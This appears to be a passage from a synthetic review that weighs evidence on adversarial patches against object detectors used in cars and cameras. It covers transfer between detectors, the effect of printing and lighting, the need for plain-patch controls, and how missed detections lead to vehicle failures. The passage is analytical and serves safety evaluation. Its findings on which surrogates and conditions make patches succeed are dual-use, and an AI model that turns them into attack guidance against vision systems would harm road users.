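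Researchers also use public models because a white-box attack requires the weights, which carmakers keep private. As in the pedestrian studies, the lack of an alternative doesn't make a public model representative. This reason is also weaker for products whose weights are public, such as Frigate's default models and Autoware's detectors. Availability can also keep relevant models out of a study. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family, which many of Frigate's users run, because their training method needs a backbone that has already learned to resist attacks, and nobody had released one for YOLO.

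Tests on a downloaded model put no road users at risk. Chen and colleagues used a real car, but they drove it in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour so that their signs would not disturb other traffic. The same precautions limit what the experiment can show. A person drove the car while a phone recorded video, and the researchers ran the detector on the recorded frames, so no part of the car reacted to the missed sign. A safe experiment like this supports a claim about the detector but does not test premise D.

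The most ambitious argument is that white-box results describe the worst case. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both justify their tests this way. An attacker who knows a detector f completely can choose the most harmful of all the patches p that the rules allow, so any other permitted patch q must leave the detector with at least as high a score:

AP of f under q ≥ minimum over p of (AP of f under p)

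A defence that holds up against the most harmful patch will also hold up against attackers who know less, but an experiment tests only the best patch that one search found, and a different search may find a more harmful one. When Yan and colleagues attacked YOLOv5 on INRIA, a patch computed on YOLOv5 itself reduced its mAP to 6.2, while a patch computed on YOLOv2 reduced it to either 5.0 or 0.3. The figure is uncertain because the header of their table and their description of it disagree about which axis shows the victim. A white-box attack therefore shows only that a detector is at least that vulnerable, and a detector that withstands one may still be unsafe.

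The inequality also applies to only one detector at a time, so it puts no limit on how a second detector will perform under the same patch or one computed for it. FCOS and DN-DETR were both trained on COCO, and Li and colleagues took the undefended versions of both from the same toolbox. An engineer who treated the FCOS result as a worst case for a product containing DN-DETR would expect an AP of at least 54 under attack, but the same attack method, computed on DN-DETR, reduced its AP to 2.4.

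## Whether an attack on one detector fools another

Because a white-box result covers only one detector, premise B, that an attack computed on one detector fools another, needs evidence of its own.

### Why two detectors may share a weakness

Two detectors trained on similar photographs may rely on similar features, such as the outline of a head above a pair of shoulders, so a pattern that disrupts those features could fool both. The detectors may also share parts. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR predict boxes in different ways, but the versions that Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) attacked in *AdvSerial* both have a ResNet-50 backbone.

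A simple approximation shows how transfer depends on similarity. Let s be the score that a detector gives to a person, and let g be its gradient, the direction of change in the pixels that raises s fastest. If an attacker changes the image by a small amount ε directly against the surrogate's gradient, the target's score changes by about

−ε × |g of the target| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 1, the change harms the target as much as any change of that size could. If it is 0.2, the harm is a fifth as large, and if it is 0 or negative, the target's score does not fall. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use this cosine to measure how alike detectors are. Patches change pixels by large amounts, so the formula is only a rough guide to how they transfer.

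There are also reasons to expect that an attack won't transfer. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* notes that differently trained models may base their predictions on different features. Even with identical weights, an attack may have a different effect at another image size. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) points out that YOLO and Faster R-CNN accept images of various sizes, and treats transfer between sizes as a separate question. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), patches computed on low-resolution datasets such as INRIA usually do badly on high-resolution driving scenes. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about cars, because so many attack studies use INRIA.

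The label set matters if a patch works by imitating another class, like the teddy bear patch of Thys and colleagues. Post-processing can matter too. Yan and colleagues designed part of their TriPatch attack to disrupt non-maximum suppression, a final step in which many detectors delete overlapping boxes on the same object. YOLOv10 does not use this step.

### Design and training data

A target can differ from the surrogate in its architecture, its training data, or both. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018) tests these cases separately for attacks on programs that detect edited images. The same division is useful for object detectors.

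An attack should transfer most easily to a detector with the same architecture and training data as the one it was made for. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that patches for hiding people transferred well to retrained copies of the detectors they were made for. However, the printed stop sign failed on Wang and colleagues' copy of Faster R-CNN, which suggests that such transfer is unreliable, although the printing may have contributed to the failure.

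*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* tested an attack across two Faster R-CNN detectors with the same architecture but different training data. It computed alterations to images using a detector trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, then used the altered images to attack one trained only on VOC 2007. The second detector's mAP fell from 58.7 to 13.1. But the first detector's training data included all of the second's, and the attack altered whole images instead of adding a patch.

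Most patch studies test patches across different architectures trained on the same data. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) computed patches on YOLOv2 and tried them on three other detectors, all trained on COCO. The patches failed on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. On YOLOv3 they succeeded in 10.5 to 13.8% of cases, mostly within one range of viewing angles.

| | Same training data | Different training data |
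|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | *Making an Invisibility Cloak*: patches transferred well to retrained copies | *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*: mAP fell from 58.7 to 13.1, with overlapping training sets |
| **Different architecture** | *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*: success of 10.5 to 13.8% on YOLOv3, none on Mask R-CNN | Huang and colleagues: failure rate of a 3D detector rose from 36.0% to between 36.2 and 65.8%, depending on the patch |

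A detector that an attacker has never used may still have been trained on the same photographs as the surrogate. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tests its patches on 21 detectors, all of them YOLO models pretrained on COCO. Even if the patches fooled all 21, that would be weak evidence that they would fool a camera whose maker trained its detector on private footage.

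It is uncertain whether shared design or shared training data matters more for transfer. The most thorough study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target among 60 programs that recognise manipulated images. Attacks transferred more when the two programs shared a backbone or training data. The most important factor was the backbone under one attack and the training data under another. These programs don't draw boxes around objects, so the result may not hold for object detectors, but it is a reason to doubt any general transfer rate reported without naming the attack.

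### Old patches on newer detectors

Huang and colleagues designed a pattern, AdvSerial, to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras mounted above them. They compared it with seven published patterns, using the files the original researchers had released. All the patches in the table below were made to fool YOLOv2, the only model for which every earlier method offered a patch. The targets in the last three columns are the smallest versions of newer YOLO models. All four detectors were pretrained on COCO.

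| Patch | Success rate on YOLOv2 | Recall of YOLOv8n | Recall of YOLOv10n | Recall of YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 52.6% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| NatPatch | 69.1% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| T-SEA | 46.3% | 95.4% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| AdvReal | 54.1% | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

Huang and colleagues write that older patches such as NatPatch and AdvPatch (the usual name for the attack by Thys and colleagues) left recall and precision above 95% on all three newer models. Their table supports this for precision, but recall fell as low as 92.0%. Patches that hid people from YOLOv2 about half the time or more still had little effect on the newer models. AdvSerial was much more effective against YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, but hardly more effective than the other patches against YOLOv12n.

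The table has no row for people without a patch, so even the small losses may partly be ordinary misses. Plain white, grey and random patterns had a "success" rate of 13 to 17% on YOLOv2, so it seems to have missed more people wearing a blank patch than the newer models missed under most of the attacks.

A success on YOLOv2 is therefore weak evidence that the same printed pattern will fool a camera with a recent detector. Recent detectors may still have the weakness, however. Yan and colleagues compared attacks that seem to have been computed afresh for each detector, and found that AdvPatch left YOLOv8 with only 16.2 mAP on INRIA. Their test also differs in that they pasted the patches onto photographs taken at street level, but it suggests that the old pattern has lost more of its effect than the method used to make it. A camera owner may have little to fear from a patch downloaded from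 an old paper, but much more from an attacker who can use the detector's public weights to make a new one.

Huang and colleagues also computed AdvSerial patches on other surrogates. A patch from YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 in 87.1% of cases, and patches from Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models in about 74%. Patches from YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR in 16.2 to 61.9% of cases and Faster R-CNN in only 3.8 to 29.9%. The Faster R-CNN range is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, in which an AdvSerial patch from YOLOv2 fooled Faster R-CNN in 79.2% of cases. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how often patches from YOLO models fool Faster R-CNN.

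Other studies also disagree about this route. Thys and colleagues found that their YOLOv2 patches did not work well on Faster R-CNN, whereas *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports that YOLO patches are effective against Faster R-CNN and that Faster R-CNN patches are weak against YOLO. Knowing which two architectures are involved is evidently not enough to predict whether a patch will transfer.

The test most relevant to a private product used Sparse4D-v3, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions using several cameras and successive frames. COCO has no three-dimensional boxes, so this model must have learned at least part of its task from other data. Without a patch, it failed in 36.0% of cases on images from nuScenes. T-SEA and AdvReal barely changed that rate, to 36.2%, but AdvTshirt, an older pattern for clothing, raised it to 64.6% and AdvSerial to 65.8%. AP fell much less,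 from 60.0 to 54.5 with AdvTshirt and 51.9 with AdvSerial.

This is some evidence that a patch can transfer to a model with a different design and different data. Simply covering the clothes does not seem to be the cause, because T-SEA had almost no effect. AdvSerial was the strongest patch, as it had been on the three newer YOLO models, but the earlier patches ranked differently. AdvReal had worked better than AdvTshirt on all three YOLO models but had no effect on Sparse4D-v3, so anyone judging from the YOLO results would have wrongly expected AdvReal to be the greater threat of the two.

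### Transfer tables from two other studies

Yan and colleagues computed TriPatch separately on eight detectors and tried each patch on all eight. As mentioned earlier, their text and the header of their table disagree about which axis shows the victim. The reading in the text is more plausible, because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest victim for nearly every patch, as it is for most attacks in the paper's separate comparison of methods. On that reading, these are some of the mAP scores that remained on INRIA:

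| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 32.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 32.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.2 | 10.2 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 28.4 |

YOLOv2's accuracy collapses under every patch, even one computed on Faster R-CNN. Testing only YOLOv2 would therefore have suggested that attacks transfer almost perfectly. Faster R-CNN still scores between 28 and 44 mAP, and the patch computed on it lowers its score only slightly more than most of the others do.

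These results look much more favourable to attackers than those of Huang and colleagues, who found that YOLOv8n still detected most people despite patches from YOLOv2. The difference may come from the patches, the viewing angle or the image size. It may also come partly from a missing control, since Yan and colleagues do not show how far a plain or random patch lowers the same scores. They list their detectors by architecture but not by training data, so their results can't be assigned to a column of the two-by-two table. They assume an attacker who knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data, but a test on public models trained on the same images would not represent that attacker.

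Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked detectors that combine an ordinary camera image with an infrared one. Their attack, CamoShift, transferred very well between three models. The figures are success rates on DroneVehicle, a set of aerial images of vehicles:

| Attack computed on | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 59.3% |
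| C2Former | 82.8% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| COMO | 78.4% | 87.0% | 64.2% |

The attack's success depends more on the target than on the surrogate. COMO resists every version of the attack about equally well, including the one built using COMO itself. However, all three models were trained on the same dataset, and the attack not only adds a patch but also digitally cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image and pastes it back a short distance away. Zhu, Ming and colleagues say this shift represents mismatches between two cameras in a moving scene, but a printed pattern alone would not cause it. Putting the vehicle in the wrong place could easily cause errors in any detector that relies on the two images lining up.

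An earlier attack, CDUPatch, doesn't move the vehicle, so the comparison with it avoids this complication. When computed on COMO, CDUPatch succeeded in 54.5% of cases on COMO, 51.6% on YOLOv8 and 56.6% on C2Former, so it transferred with almost no loss. The RandomPatch baseline stayed at about 3 to 5%. Shared training images may be part of the reason CDUPatch transferred so well, but the comparison can't confirm this because it has no target trained on another dataset.

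### One surrogate or several

An attacker who doesn't know the target can compute one patch on several surrogates together, in the hope of finding a weakness common to them all. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested their patch, AdvAD, on those two and on SSD, so SSD was the only model that had played no part in the computation. These are its mAP scores on COCO:

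| Pattern | Computed on | mAP of SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | no model | 56.9 |
| Random noise | no model | 56.2 |
| White | no model | 52.1 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 40.1 |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv5 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 32.1 |

Comparing the attacks with control patterns is more informative than comparing them with clean images. AdvAD lowers SSD's mAP by 20 points more than a white patch does, and AdvPatch lowers it by nearly 15 points more. Most of the transfer therefore needed only one surrogate. The second added at most 5.4 points, some of which may come from other differences between the two methods. The paper's headline average of 28.3 mAP includes both surrogates, so it overstates the effect on an unknown detector.

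Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also changed the set of surrogates. Including SSD among them lowered SSD's own score only from 32.1 to 30.7. YOLOv5 scored higher when the patch was computed on YOLOv5 and SSD (33.1) than when it was computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD (28.2). This is strange, since a patch computed partly on YOLOv5 should harm it more, but the optimisation may have favoured SSD in that pair. Like Yan and colleagues, they do not state what data the detectors were trained on.

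Liu and colleagues designed camouflage for a whole car using four surrogate detectors, two with convolutional backbones and two with transformer backbones, chosen because their gradients pointed in different directions. In a driving simulator, the camouflage lowered confidence below 50% in 82.1% of images for unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% for unseen transformers. The rate for the surrogates themselves was only 76.8%, perhaps because the selection favoured unusual models that were harder to fool. On a printed 1:18 scale model, the rates for unseen detectors fell to 72.8% and 70.6%.

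The choice of surrogates mattered more than their number. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, made a much worse pair than two dissimilar models, and adding a fifth detector to the four helped little. This agrees with the approximation above, because a second surrogate with nearly the same gradient as the first adds hardly any information about what an unknown target might respond to.

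*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) also supports using several surrogates. On clothing worn in front of a thermal camera, a pattern computed on several models worked clearly better across nine other detectors than one computed on YOLOv9 alone. But more surrogates are not always better. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, patches computed on several models did better than those from Faster R-CNN but worse than those from YOLO alone. The size of a single surrogate may also matter. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024) found that patches from larger models transferred better than patches from smaller ones.

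These results make an attack's failure to transfer less reassuring. A product that resists a patch computed on one small YOLO model may still be vulnerable to a patch computed on a larger or more varied set of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* warns that a low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many pairs, can hide weaknesses that another surrogate exposes.

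### What a fair test would need

A test meant to support a claim about a privately trained product should use a target that differs from the surrogate in both design and training data. Researchers can run such a test without a manufacturer's help, for instance by computing a patch on COCO models and trying it on Autoware's public camera detector *tensorrt bevdet*, which was trained on nuScenes. The result would not establish whether the patch fools a particular car's detector, but it would remove the objection that both models were trained on the same images.

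The test also needs a control, a plain or random pattern of the same size in the same position, like the noise patch of Thys and colleagues. In Huang and colleagues' tests, blank and random patterns fooled Faster R-CNN in 5.5 to 6.3% of cases, so their lowest transfer rate, 3.8%, is not evidence of transfer. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) includes the control by measuring each detector's loss of AP relative to its score with reference patterns. The average loss in its transfer table is about 37%.

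An attack that lowers another detector's confidence may still fail to fool it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches computed on Faster R-CNN lowered confidence by 39.1% on average across the detectors tested. A drop of that size would take a score of 0.90 to about 0.55, which a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still accept.

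Finally, researchers should report every target they tried, including those that the patch failed to fool. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* does this, stating that its patches did not transfer to two of its three targets. Huang and colleagues show in a table that YOLOv12n, the newest of three YOLO models, still detected 92.4% of the people, but their discussion of AdvSerial's transfer gives only the stronger results on YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n. A reader who skipped the table could easily conclude that the attack works on recent YOLO models in general.

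## Whether a digital attack survives in the physical world

Most of the transfer tests used digital images, in which a program pastes the pattern with exactly the colours it computed. These tests do not establish premise C, that the attack survives printing, distance, light and the camera.

### What changes on the way to the detector

Printer inks cannot match every colour in a digital file, so printing changes the attack pattern. At twice the distance from the camera, a printed patch covers only a quarter as many pixels. A slanted view squeezes it in one direction, and folds in paper or cloth bend it. Sun, shade and lamps alter its brightness and contrast, and movement or poor focus blurs it. The camera then processes the picture and often compresses it before the detector receives it.

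*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, published in January 2025, compares the original files of patches with photographs of the printed patches taken by a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 99% of the pixels differed. But this count includes even the slightest change, and 78% of the pixels also differed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change in a single pixel is more informative, averaging 221 on a scale of 0 to 255 between file and photographed print, and 75 between two photographs of the same scene.

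Attackers prepare for such changes with expectation over transformation, the method of random variation that Thys and colleagues used. This method searches for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views. Suppose pattern A lowers the score for a person to 0.1 in one exact view but leaves it at 0.9 in four others, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all five. The averages are 0.74 and 0.40, so the method selects B.

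Optimizing a pattern in simulation prepares it only for the changes that the simulation includes and gets right. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor physical results of earlier car camouflage partly to unrealistic rendering. They explain that the most realistic rendering programs cannot calculate how to improve a pattern, and that those that can do so use simplified lighting, so they combine the two kinds.

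### How much of the effect survives

The end-to-end study tested the same patches pasted and printed. The researchers computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using two known attacks with their default settings. They then printed the patches on an industrial machine worth about $35,000 and photographed the objects from half a metre away. These are the average confidence scores:

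| Detector | No patch | Patch pasted digitally | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

For YOLOv3, the drop shrank from 0.41 to 0.08, so about a fifth of the effect survived printing, compared with about a quarter for Faster R-CNN. The attacks were not very strong even before printing. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches hid the cup and the plant from YOLOv3 but hid nothing from Faster R-CNN, and the printed patches hid nothing from either. The car in the paper's laboratory tests is 33 cm long, and the paper describes no control with a plain sticker. The experiment is good evidence that a digital attack can lose most of its effect in print, but a stronger attack might keep more.

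An older and larger test took place outside the laboratory. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, printed 60 patches designed to make three COCO-trained detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed them with phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and took 1,011 pictures. The table shows how often each detector fell for the patches computed on it:

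| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing explains only part of the drop, because the printed patches were also smaller. They generally covered about 2% of the image, compared with 5 to 25% for the pasted ones. Among patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 7% of the pasted cases and 15% of the printed ones, so the gap disappears by this measure. The gap remains for false objects of any kind, which the detector reported in 80% of the pasted cases and 41% of the printed ones, though the printed patches in this group were probably still smaller.

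*Segment and Complete* (2021) later provided more accurate boxes for the patches in these photographs. These boxes would probably change the rates above very little, because APRICOT's definition of success requires little overlap, and Braunegg and colleagues found only slightly lower rates when they required an IoU of at least 0.5.

Some attacks lose much less. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports that printed clothing hid people from YOLOv2 in 87% of digital tests, in up to 100% of physical tests when the person stood still, and in 77% when the person moved. The 100% is the best result and may not be typical. The car camouflage computed on four surrogates, described in the previous section, lost only about ten percentage points between the simulator and a printed 1:18 model. An engineer therefore cannot estimate an attack's physical success rate by reducing its digital rate by a fixed amount.

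### Whether the pattern or the covering does the harm

A poster held in front of the chest hides part of a person, whatever is printed on it. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues controlled for this better than most studies do. They took 630 photographs at 15 locations, with people holding posters at two heights and two distances. Besides the computed patterns, they tested a white poster, part of a painting that resembled their best pattern, and the best pattern held upside down.

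The computed patterns lowered detection more than these controls did. The upside-down poster is an especially good control because it has the same size, colours and texture as the upright one. It did a poor job of lowering detection, which indicates that the upright pattern exploited something specific in the detector. In the digital version of the test, YOLOv2's AP for people fell from 63.6 to 48.0 with a plain grey patch and to 10.7 with the computed one, so covering alone accounted for about 16 of the 53 lost points.

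Wu and colleagues also printed eight shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations. The shirts based on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in about 50% of the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. With only about 40 photographs of each shirt, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65%, even if the photographs were independent. FCOS, the detector most vulnerable to the posters, was quite robust to the shirts.

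In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), plain squares harmed detection nearly as much as computed patches. The researchers attached printed patches to a stop sign in front of a small research car. The car's onboard computer ran YOLOv5n, which they had trained on German traffic signs pasted onto views from the car's own camera. They computed three patches on YOLOv5m, a larger model trained on the same images, and compared them with white and black squares. Each test lasted 15 seconds, with the car and the sign stationary.

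For the largest patches, these are the average changes in the detector's confidence in the stop sign, worked out from the published figures:

| Distance | Confidence without a patch | Change with plain squares | Change with computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

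At the shortest distance, a plain square caused over 70% of the drop in confidence that the computed pattern caused. From 0.45 metres on, the computed patterns lowered confidence no more than plain squares did, and slightly less at the two longest distances. The smallest patches provide the clearest evidence that the pattern matters. At 0.30 metres they lowered confidence by 0.18 on average, while plain squares of the same size had almost no effect. By 0.38 metres the drop had shrunk to about 0.01.

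D'Urso and colleagues conclude that studies of physical attacks need plain patches for comparison, and their results support this. Without the plain squares, the attack would appear to work at close range and weaken with distance, but the comparison shows that most of that effect comes from covering part of the sign. The study reports the detector's confidence but not the share of frames in which it missed the sign, so there is no success rate to compare with that of the shirts.

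APRICOT has no plain printed patches for comparison. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that detectors often reported round patches as frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions or books. An ordinary piece of colourful cardboard might have caused some of these errors. The rates at which detectors reported the intended object are therefore better evidence of an attack than the higher rates at which they reported any false object.

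### Where the effect goes

To look for the cause of the loss, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, laid printed patches on them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" removed the effects of a real body, folds and the difference in size, yet the patches worked only slightly better than the large posters. Since the prints looked faithful, they concluded that the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression were mainly responsible.

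The end-to-end study instead gives printed colours and the noise between photographs as the cause. The paper dolls cannot show which explanation is correct, because they were also printed and photographed.

Lighting may matter more than either study assumed. For *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues prepared 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs from around the world so that a program could place a digital patch on each sign with the right position, angle and lighting. To match the lighting, the program changes every pixel of the patch by the same rule:

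new value = α × old value + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and the program estimates both from the sign in the photograph. On a dull day, α might be 0.5 and β 0.1. Black then changes from 0 to 0.1 and white from 1 to 0.6, so the patch has half its original contrast. The researchers checked their method against 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

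They compared these signs with the usual kind of digital test, in which a program pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a background. The detectors had learned from traffic-sign images rather than COCO, and the attacks were white-box. The figures are the share of detected signs that the detector missed or misclassified once they carried a patch:

| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
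| One of 10 × 10 inches | drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| One of 10 × 10 inches | photographed | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | photographed | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

For the small patch, the simpler test roughly doubled the success rate. When Hingun and colleagues switched off the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Correcting the angle had a smaller effect. Adding random colour changes and noise while computing the patches made no significant difference, so expectation over transformation doesn't automatically make up for poor light. Wu and colleagues similarly found that simulating crumpled fabric during the computation made their shirts less effective.

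The paper's conclusion that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs is too reassuring. In the table, 28.0% is the lowest of three results for the small patch, and two large patches succeed on more than four signs in five. But two large patches would cover over a third of a 36-inch-wide stop sign, and the published tables include no results for plain patches, so part of that success may come simply from covering the sign. The test is also a simulation, since the patches on the 14,651 signs were never printed or photographed.

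Braunegg and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that digital results correlated with physical ones, and Braunegg and colleagues inferred that an attacker could develop a patch digitally with some confidence. In *REAP*, however, Hingun and colleagues found only a poor correlation between results on drawn signs and results on photographed ones. Both findings can be true, because the older studies compared patches and detectors, while *REAP* compared classes of sign. A digital test may help identify the better of two patches but predict poorly which signs are at risk.

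### Scale models and projectors

Painting a whole vehicle is expensive, so researchers often test camouflage on model vehicles. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained a program to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resemble their surroundings and escape detection. On 400 COCO images, this repainting cut Faster R-CNN's AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 from 85.6 to about 16. Repainting the vehicles without trying to fool the detector lowered AP to about 66.

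For the physical test, they projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models 18 cm long in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone. They report a success rate of 100%, based on 15 images. Even if these were a random sample, an attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed 15 times in a row about once in 20 tries:

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

Fang and colleagues considered the sample too small for a reliable AP. Their rate also depends on high confidence thresholds, 0.948 for aerial images and 0.806 for COCO. For two of the four image groups, they report only that confidence stayed below 0.55 and 0.71, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 might still have detected some of the vehicles.

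As a control, the researchers projected the unaltered picture onto the model. The detector's confidence stayed almost unchanged, so the projection itself did not cause the attack's effect. They report no physical test of harmless repainting, which had lowered AP by about 20 points in the digital test. The projector also stood next to the camera and showed a pattern made for that one view, so the result doesn't show how painted camouflage would look from another angle or in daylight.

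The end-to-end study projected its pattern onto the object instead of printing it, and computed the pattern from camera images of the lit object. Outdoors, YOLOv4's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. These objects were full-size, but the test included only one of each. In the laboratory, the projector altered the image about four times as much as a printed patch did, partly because its light spilled onto the surroundings. The paper describes no control with plain light, so glare may have caused some of the drop in confidence. The method also requires a stationary object with a suitable surface, and it worked less well on dark colours.

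### Which conditions have had adequate controls

| Condition | Test | Object | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, at two distances | Wu and colleagues | people with posters | white, painted and upside-down posters |
| Cloth | Wu and colleagues | a person in printed shirts | the person without such a shirt |
| Distance and patch size | D’Urso and colleagues | stop sign, 0.3 to 0.9 m away | white and black squares |
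| Viewing angle | Braunegg and colleagues | patches in public places | none |
| Outdoor light | Hingun and colleagues | simulated patches on photographed signs | signs without a patch |
| Camouflage on vehicles | Fang and colleagues | 18 cm models | unaltered projection |

The evidence for Premise C is strongest for people carrying or wearing a printed pattern at ordinary distances. The posters were full-size and tested with proper controls, and the shirts covered no more of the body than other clothes would. But these tests used detectors that are now several years old.

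For traffic signs, the only test in the table that compares printed adversarial patches with plain ones covers distances up to 0.9 metres. The driving test by Chen and colleagues included a real stop sign for comparison, but no sign with an equally conspicuous pattern that was not designed to fool the detector, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the computed design.

Steep angles are almost untested. Only 15 of the APRICOT photographs show a patch turned by more than 45 degrees, and no detector reported the intended object in any of them. No test in the table compares a printed attack with a harmless print while separately varying motion blur, compression or night-time light, although all three affect a camera on a moving car.

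## When missed detections become system failures

Premise D is that the detector's errors make the system act wrongly. Whether they do depends on how the rest of the software handles them, and few attack studies test this. *SoK*, which reviews 53 papers, lists the general lack of system-level tests among the field's most serious gaps.

### What follows the detector in a car

The detector returns boxes for each frame. The tracker links boxes of the same object across frames and estimates where it should appear next. Another module predicts where other road users will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A missed detection changes the car's behaviour only if the tracker has lost the object, or never registered it, when the planner needs to react to it.

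*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in half of all frames, and each miss is as random as a coin toss, the chance that 14 given frames are all misses is:

0.5¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006

As in the earlier stop-sign example, a crash is far more likely if the same share of misses comes in long blocks, for example because glare lasts a second at a time.

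*The missing link* (2021) concludes that engineers who have to argue that a car is safe need an explicit formula connecting the probability of an error in a single frame, which detector tests measure, to the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors. The formula may have to change with the conditions, because conditions can affect how errors depend on one another. Errors other than misses can also form a dangerous sequence. If the detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

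Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support this emphasis on sequences. When a car followed another vehicle, the share of runs without a collision rose with the share of time it detected that vehicle, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even a car that rarely detected the other vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

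Whether a missed detection causes a failure also depends on traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates vehicle failures from perception errors, puts the probability that the vehicle ahead is slowing down on a highway at 0.021 to 0.028, depending on speed. Many random misses therefore happen when the car has nothing to react to. An attacker who puts a patch on a stop sign, however, can cause a miss where the car has to brake.

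### Five stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested five pairings of attack and detector, using three published attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE. They could not obtain source code for any of the three, so they reproduced RP2 and FTE and used sign images supplied by SIB's researchers. They printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside, and filmed them with a phone from a driving lane, in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres. They ran at least 400 frames from each band through each detector.

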